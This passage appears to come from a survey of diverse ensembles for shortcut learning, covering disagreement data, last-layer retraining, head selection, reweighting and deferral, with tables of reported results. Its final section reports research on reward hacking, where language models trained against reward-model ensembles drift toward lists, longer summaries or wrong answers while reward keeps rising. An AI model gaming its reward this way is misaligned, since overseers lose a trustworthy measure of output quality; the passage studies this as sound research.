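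How often the model combines features in new ways depends on how long it trains. At first, its pictures contain many new combinations but don't look much like the real data. After a very long time, it reproduces the training data accurately, including the correlation. In between, its pictures look roughly right and still contain new combinations. For example, if every heart in the training set is the same colour, the model may draw one in a different colour. Scimeca and colleagues used 3,000 pictures from this middle stage as disagreement data.

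They trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks on three tasks with completely correlated cues, trying five diversity losses, including a version of DivDis's. To find out which cue a member relied on, they tested it on images where only one cue still matched the label, and counted the cue that gave the highest accuracy. Every ordinary member relied on the shortcut. The ranges below cover the five losses:

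| Task (shortcut) | Members that left the shortcut, generated images | Members that left the shortcut, real images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple figures (colour) | 4–11% | 1–16% | 100% | 76–92% |
| Faces (ethnicity) | 2–23% | 6–38% | 92% | 76–84% |
| Celebrity portraits (pale skin) | 0–9% | 0–14% | 86% | 65–86% |

The accuracies are averaged over ensemble members and measured on images with the same correlation as the training set. The "real images" were photographs or figures in which the cues no longer went together, so the results with them show what the same losses could achieve with suitable data.

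Generated images led some members to use other cues, but at least 77% still relied on the shortcut, and accuracy usually fell. Members that stopped relying on colour mostly used scale instead, and no more than 2% of all members used shape. If shape were the core feature, a user would have to train 100 networks to get one or two that relied on it. The ensemble's accuracy on the non-shortcut cues rose by 2.9 to 8.2 points for the figures, 3.4 to 5.0 for the faces and 0.5 to 2.0 for the portraits.

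Scimeca and colleagues emphasise that generated images produced almost as much diversity in members' predictions as real ones, usually within 5%. On the faces, however, the most successful loss moved 38% of members off the shortcut with real images and only 23% with generated ones. Similar amounts of disagreement can therefore accompany quite different changes in what members have learned. One possible reason is that members can recognise generated images by their flaws, and so disagree about them while still using the shortcut on real images.

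These experiments also used some data from outside the training distribution, because the researchers chose the weight on each diversity loss using real images in which the cues no longer went together. They suggest stopping the diffusion model at the stage that increases diversity most with the smallest loss of accuracy. Someone with only the training set would have to choose the weight on the diversity loss in some similar way, which the paper doesn't test.

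### Comparing a network with an earlier version of itself

Disagreement can also help a user find minority images already in a collection. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) compare a fully trained network with either a copy saved earlier in training or the same network with some last-layer units randomly switched off. They obtain labels for the held-out images on which the two versions' predictions differ most, then use those images to adjust the last layer.

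They prove that disagreement is higher on minority examples under some simple assumptions. Let *c* and *s* be the values of the core feature and the shortcut in one example. Both versions use the same features and add them up with different weights. The proof also assumes that the core and shortcut weights have the same total in both versions, so a version that puts Δ more weight on the shortcut puts Δ less on the core feature. Their outputs then differ by

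Δ × |*c* − *s*|

On a majority example, *c* and *s* have the same sign and partly cancel. On a minority example they have opposite signs, so their sizes add. If the core feature has size 1 and the shortcut has size 3, the outputs differ by 2Δ on the majority example and 4Δ on the minority one. This holds whichever version relies more on the shortcut. The theorem compares examples with the same label and equally large features, and it assumes the labels are correct and probabilities change linearly with the output.

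The assumption about the total weight matters a lot. Under complete correlation, the logistic model's weights grow together, say from (0.75, 0.25) to (1.5, 0.5). The output then changes by 2.5 on majority examples but by only 2 on minority ones, so the two versions disagree less on the minority by the theorem's measure. Both versions also give the wrong class a high probability on minority examples, 88% and 98%. The assumption is more plausible when the training set contains exceptions, because the model can then reduce its shortcut weight as its core weight grows.

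All four of the paper's datasets contain exceptions. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is a mention of a group defined by gender, religion or another identity. The table shows what share of the images or texts came from the worst groups:

| Dataset | All held-out data | Selected with the earlier copy | Selected with units switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
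| Waterbirds | 50% | 67% | 55% |
| CelebA | 1% | 2% | 13% |
| CivilComments | 7% | 24% | 13% |
| MultiNLI | 2% | 4% | 3% |

Disagreement found more worst-group examples than random sampling would in every case, although the increase was sometimes tiny. The effect on worst-group accuracy is harder to attribute to disagreement:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
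| Ordinary training with balanced classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer adjusted on random held-out data | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Last layer adjusted on disagreements with the earlier copy | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

On the first three datasets, most of the improvement came from adjusting the last layer on held-out data, even when the data were chosen at random. Selecting by disagreement added 1.9 and 3.7 points on the two image datasets but lost 1.4 points on CivilComments. This selection mattered most on MultiNLI, where random selection lowered accuracy.

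The method needs held-out data, labels for between 20 and 500 selected examples, and a small validation set with group labels for choosing the settings. LaBonte and colleagues also tested a simpler procedure that needs only the training set. They trained the network on 95% of it, then retrained the last layer on the other 5%, sampling each class equally often. This procedure used no group labels or tuning, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed on Waterbirds and fell from 67.4% to 64.4% on MultiNLI. Someone whose training set contains exceptions could try this before building a diverse ensemble.

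### What the training labels can't decide

If bird type and background are completely correlated in the training data, someone who wants to classify birds and someone who wants to classify backgrounds would have identical training sets. Any method that uses only the training set will give both people the same members, and it can't determine which member either person should use.

Teney and colleagues make the same point about the activity photographs, whose labels would serve equally well for recognising places. A general rule such as "choose the more complex feature" would be right for the digit-and-photograph collages but wrong whenever the simple feature defines the label. They therefore leave the choice until after training and base it on other information, such as a small labelled set from the new setting or an expert's judgement of which parts of the image each member uses.

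Exceptions in the training set can also supply this information, and both SED and the last-layer methods can use them. LaBonte and colleagues expect their own methods to do worse when the correlation has no exceptions.

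## Choosing a member, or deferring when members disagree

Training can produce one member that classifies images by the bird and another that classifies them by the background, but the training labels can't show which of them to use. A user with some outside information can pick one member and discard the other. Or the user can keep both, accept their answer when they agree, and pass the image to a person when they don't.

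### Which images to label

DivDis's second stage compares the heads on a few labelled images from the new setting and keeps the most accurate one. Lee and colleagues choose the images on which the heads' predictions are furthest apart. For each unlabelled image *x*, they calculate

Σᵢ≠ⱼ |*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*)|

where *f*ᵢ(*x*) is head *i*'s prediction, and they obtain labels for the images with the highest totals. They call this active querying and use 16 labels by default.

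When two heads disagree on an image in a two-class task, exactly one is right, so a single label can separate a perfect bird classifier from a perfect background classifier. One label was enough to pick the better head on the MNIST-CIFAR collages, but imperfect heads need more labels. Suppose the bird head is right on 90% of the images in every group, and the background is misleading in half of all images. The bird head is then right on 90% of the images where the two disagree, so a single label would pick the wrong head one time in ten. With 16 labels from these images, the chance that the bird head fails to be right on more than half is below 1 in 10,000.

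The user can also label random images, which can be done before training but wastes labels on images where the heads agree. On the collages, about 32 random labels were enough. The number needed depends on how often the shortcut misleads. If the heads disagree on half of the images, five random labels have a 97% chance of including at least one disagreement. If they disagree on only 5%, a 95% chance takes 59 labels.

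A third option needs no labels from the new setting. A person can look at Grad-CAM maps of the training images and pick the head that relies on the right part of the picture. A program could do the same if the dataset has boxes or outlines around the objects. This method suits collages, where the digit and the photograph occupy separate areas. It wouldn't distinguish a colour rule from a shape rule on tinted digits, because the maps for both would highlight the digit.

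### What a few labels can do

For random labelling, Lee and colleagues calculate how many labels guarantee a good choice. Let N be the number of heads and Δ the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. The user will pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ after labelling

*m* = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

images. For two heads that are 90% and 50% accurate, a 95% guarantee takes 55 labels. With 100 heads and the same gap, it takes 104. Halving the gap quadruples the number, but choosing wrongly between two nearly equal heads also costs less. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer labels will often do.

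Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two methods that learn directly from the new labels. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, each method received between 4 and 128 labelled images from the new setting. One baseline added minority images to the training set and trained an ordinary network. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained an ordinary network and then retrained its last layer on labelled images balanced across the groups. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either baseline with 128.

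DivDis needs so few labels because it uses them only to choose between two rules, whereas the baselines have to learn about the core feature from their labelled images. But DivDis had already trained on unlabelled images in which the shortcut was often wrong, and the baselines didn't use those images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing between heads. The baselines also had an advantage, because someone had sorted their labelled images by group.

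No number of labels will help if every member has learned the wrong rule. For this reason, Benoit and colleagues call the first stage the most critical. In their experiments, they skip the second stage and assume an oracle picks the best member.

### Why oracle selection overstates accuracy

Oracle selection uses the true test labels to pick the member whose score a paper reports. This is a reasonable way to check whether any member has learned the core feature, but a user with only a few labels may pick a different member.

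The highest of many test scores is also partly luck. If 64 members were all truly 70% accurate and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 75% on a test set of 400 images. Members of a real ensemble share many errors, which makes the effect smaller.

An oracle can also select the best member separately for each test set. Rubinstein and colleagues do this with their ImageNet test sets, so the good scores they report across these sets may come from different members. A user who doesn't know which kind of image will come next can't switch members this way.

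### Averaging and reweighting

Averaging the members avoids the choice, but a right member and a wrong one can cancel out. If the background member assigns the gull a 0.99 probability of being a landbird and the bird member assigns 0.90 to waterbird, the average for landbird is (0.99 + 0.10)/2 = 0.545. The ensemble is wrong because the wrong member is slightly more confident. With four such background members and one bird member, the average for landbird would be 0.812.

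Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, propose a method between averaging and picking one member, called HyRe. (Two of them also worked on DivDis.) HyRe keeps every head but gives more weight to those that do well on a few labelled examples. If head *k* makes *L*ₖ errors on them, its weight is

*w*ₖ = exp(−*L*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−*L*ⱼ)

Each extra error divides a head's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. With two heads and one label on which they disagree, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, which is enough to correct the average on every minority image if the heads are equally confident. If only one head in a hundred classifies by the bird, and the other 99 misclassify every labelled minority image, that head outweighs the rest combined after five such labels.

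Most of the HyRe experiments use reward models, which score a language model's answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Each ensemble has 100 heads on one shared network. There is no diversity loss. Instead, each head's output includes that of a fixed, randomly initialised network, which helps to keep the heads from becoming identical. Lee and colleagues tested the ensembles on RewardBench, a suite of 27 datasets in which the model must pick the better of two answers:

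| Base model | Original model | Average of 100 heads | HyRe, 10 labels per dataset | Best head (oracle selection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5% | 84.5% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4% | 87.1% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% | 96.4% |

Averaging never beat the original model. Ten labels per dataset, or 270 in total, recovered between 42% and 66% of the oracle's advantage over the average. With one label per dataset, the second model's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.5%.

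Keeping several heads helped as labels accumulated. In a separate test, a much sharper weighting put almost all the weight on one head, and accuracy was 92.9% with either 1 label or 20. With the standard weights, accuracy rose from 92.7% with 1 label to 93.7% with 20. Counting errors also worked better than using cross-entropy. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one mislabelled example can nearly eliminate a good head.

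Labelling the examples with the most disagreement helped HyRe much less than it helped DivDis. One rule HyRe can use to choose examples is BALD, the usual mutual-information measure of disagreement, with the members weighted. After one label, BALD's accuracy was one percentage point below that of random choice, and after 40 labels it was 89.0%, against 88.8% for random choice. A hundred heads can differ in many ways, so a single disagreement may reveal little about which head to trust.

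These results concern preferences, where different heads may each be right for different people. HyRe did less well on changes like those that expose a shortcut. On Camelyon17, it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. It beat fine-tuning there with 4 or 8 labelled patches, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number of patches grew. On four other datasets, including the toxic comments in CivilComments, HyRe did no better than averaging. Lee and colleagues suspect that none of the heads had learned the right behaviour.

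### Deferring on 1,000 images

Deferral doesn't require the user to know which member is right. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 bird photographs, 100 of which are minority images. Member A relies on the background and misclassifies exactly those 100. Member B uses the bird itself and is 90% accurate on both majority and minority images. The system answers when the two members agree and sends the image to a person when they disagree.

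| | Majority images | Minority images | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 0 | Answers correctly |
| Only A right | 90 | 0 | Defers |
| Only B right | 0 | 90 | Defers |
| Both wrong | 0 | 10 | Answers wrongly |

The members disagree on 180 images, which include 90 of A's 100 errors. If the person labels all 180 correctly, 10 errors remain. Sending 180 random images to the person would catch only about 18 of A's errors. If B were a second copy of A, as in a deep ensemble whose members all learned the shortcut, the system would defer on no images and make all 100 errors.

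The 10 remaining errors are all on minority images. A is wrong on every minority image, so B agrees with it on one only when B is also wrong. The system's overall accuracy of 98.8% on the images it answers therefore hides the fact that it is wrong on every minority image it answers.

Half of the deferrals are unnecessary, because A was right. That share rises as minority images become rarer. With 10 minority images in 1,000, the members would disagree on 108 images, but A would be wrong on only 9 of them, so the person would see eleven false alarms for each real error. Making B more accurate would reduce the false alarms, because B's errors cause them.

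The same example shows why accuracy on disagreements can be a poor way to choose a member. A and B each classify 900 of the 1,000 images correctly, so each is right on 90 of the 180 images where they disagree. Labelling all 180 would produce a tie, even though worst-group accuracy is 0% for A and 90% for B. The choice was easier for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC because the background was misleading in half of the unlabelled images. When few images contradict the shortcut, practitioners should record the background along with each label and compare the members on minority images alone.

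### When the second member learns something else

Diversity training doesn't guarantee that B learns the core feature. In the table, A stays the same and B varies. The last column gives the AUROC of disagreement as a detector of A's errors.

| What B does | Images deferred | A's errors caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A | 0 | 0 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Goes by the bird, 90% accurate in both groups | 180 | 90 of 100 | 0.90 |
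| Follows a second shortcut that fails independently | 180 | 90 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Follows a second shortcut that usually fails with the first | 40 | 20 of 100 | 0.59 |
| Contradicts A on a random half of the images | 500 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Contradicts A on every image | 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 0.50 |

Suppose B classifies photographs by brightness, and brightness gives the wrong answer on 10% of each group. B then makes 90 errors on majority images and 10 on minority images, just as the bird classifier did, and the system catches the same number of A's errors. Deferral can therefore work even when neither member has learned anything about birds, whereas choosing a member can't, because both rules would fail on other data.

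Two shortcuts may well fail on the same images, though. Forest photographs tend to be dark, so a gull in a forest could mislead both members. If brightness misleads B on 80 of the minority images and 20 of the majority images, the system now catches only 20 of A's errors. The user couldn't detect this change from B's overall accuracy, which is still 90%.

The last two rows describe a B that has learned to recognise unfamiliar images and reverse A's answer on them. If half of the new photographs look unfamiliar because of a different camera, and the camera is unrelated to the bird or the background, B contradicts A on half of each group. A is wrong in only 10% of those disagreements, the same share as among all the images, so deferring on them is no better than deferring at random. If every new photograph looks unfamiliar, the system catches all of A's errors, but only by deferring to a person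 on every image.

Such a B would still do very well in a test of whether disagreement detects unfamiliar images, because the members would agree on photographs from the old camera and disagree on those from the new one. D-BAT can produce a similar result without any camera cue, as it does on Benoit and colleagues' square at a spurious ratio of 0.5.

### What researchers have tested

Most experiments on diverse ensembles measure either how accurate a member or the ensemble average is, or how well the ensemble detects unfamiliar images. The uncertainty tests by D-BAT and by Rubinstein and colleagues measure detection. In one of Rubinstein and colleagues' ensembles, the members also disagreed about ordinary photographs.

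Rubinstein and colleagues also show some of the images on which their members disagreed most. One is officially labeled "cowboy hat", but "comic book" fits the picture's style equally well. A person might want to check that image, but it isn't a shortcut error. A count of useful disagreements has to separate such cases from confident errors on minority groups.

A brief search found no study that tests whether deferring when D-BAT or DivDis members disagree catches minority-group errors. The closest evidence is from *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), which tested classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence (highest class probability) is low, on five datasets where models tend to learn shortcuts. Even where this helped the worst group, it seemed to help the other groups more.

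To measure this, the paper compared each classifier with a reference that had the same average accuracy at every rate of answering but declined equally often in every group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than their references on the worst group. This would be expected if a model is confident when a shortcut misleads it, because it then declines harder images from other groups instead.

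Deferring when members with different rules disagree could avoid the problem, since it doesn't depend on either member being unsure. The arithmetic above suggests this, but the example assumes that A and B mostly make errors on different inputs. A direct test would be to train the ensemble under complete correlation and report the share of errors and the share of correct answers that it defers in each group. Comparing these shares with those from random deferral at the same rate would expose a member that merely reverses A.

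### Reward models and shared errors

Shared errors are a bigger problem for reward models than for image classifiers. Image classifiers make them only when they happen to receive a misleading image, but training a language model to score highly on a reward model pushes it towards whatever answers the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members overrate different answers.

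Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with reward models trained on pairs of answers, one of which people had preferred. If a model scores the two answers *r*₁ and *r*₂, it gives the second a probability of σ(*r*₂ − *r*₁) of being preferred. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so two members can agree on every pair while one gives much higher scores. The researchers added a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero, so that they could compare scores across members.

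They then combined five members in several ways, including the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the reward when members disagree. Scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the combined reward is 0. Five scores of 2 have the same mean but no spread, so the reward stays at 2 even if all five members have overrated the answer.

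Eisenstein and colleagues varied the members by pretraining five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and then fine-tuning each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation data, but when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, so varying only the fine-tuning seed gave less diversity.

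The ensembles improved the results. In one test, a language model wrote many summaries of a Reddit post, and a reward model or an ensemble of them picked one. A larger reward model then judged whether that summary beat an ordinary one. Summaries picked by the largest single models won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for ensembles that also differed in pretraining. Penalizing disagreement added little, since the plain mean usually did about as well as any other method.

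The judge in that test had been trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a separate language model that hadn't been trained on those data. It preferred the ensembles' outputs too, but its judgments revealed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning, which trains the model producing the outputs to raise the reward. Using a judge trained on the same data poses a problem similar to that of ordinary validation under complete correlation.

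They found five kinds of reward hacking that survived even in ensembles with different pretraining:

| Task | What training against the ensemble did |
|---|---|
| Helpful answers | About 50% took the form of a list, against about 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | The longest sequence shared with the original post doubled |
| Factual news summaries | Summaries became much shorter |
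| Factual news summaries | Fewer summaries included numbers |

Length behaves much like a shortcut. People's preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and the reward models extended that weak pattern to summaries far longer than any in their training data. Lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the language model's outputs into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Measuring disagreement can't detect these errors, for the same reason that it can't in the gull example.

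These members differed only by seed, which also determined the random sample of text used in pretraining. Later researchers have tried to make reward models differ more. In its survey of earlier work, *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that ensembles built with LoRA, which trains small additions to a network's weights, resisted reward hacking better than linear heads on a shared network. That fits the limits of a shared extractor. Zhai and colleagues (2023) used deliberately diverse LoRA members and penalised uncertain rewards, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such ensembles still start from a single pretraining run.

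*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes this line of work, including the ensemble by Zhai and colleagues, as slowing reward hacking without preventing it. The paper instead searches for answers that expose a reward model's errors, adds them to the model's training data, and reports that this makes the model harder to exploit. Like minority images in a training set, those answers provide evidence against the wrong rule, which disagreement between members cannot provide by itself.

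Using models from different developers doesn't remove the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average log-probability that four models gave to the answer "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. The four came from different families, and one was the model in training. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The judges were general language models answering a prompt, not trained reward models. The result also doesn't show that all four shared the same error, because an average can rise when only some of the judges are wrong. A rule that withheld the reward when the judges disagreed might have caught some of the incorrect solutions, but only if at least one judge had rated them incorrect.
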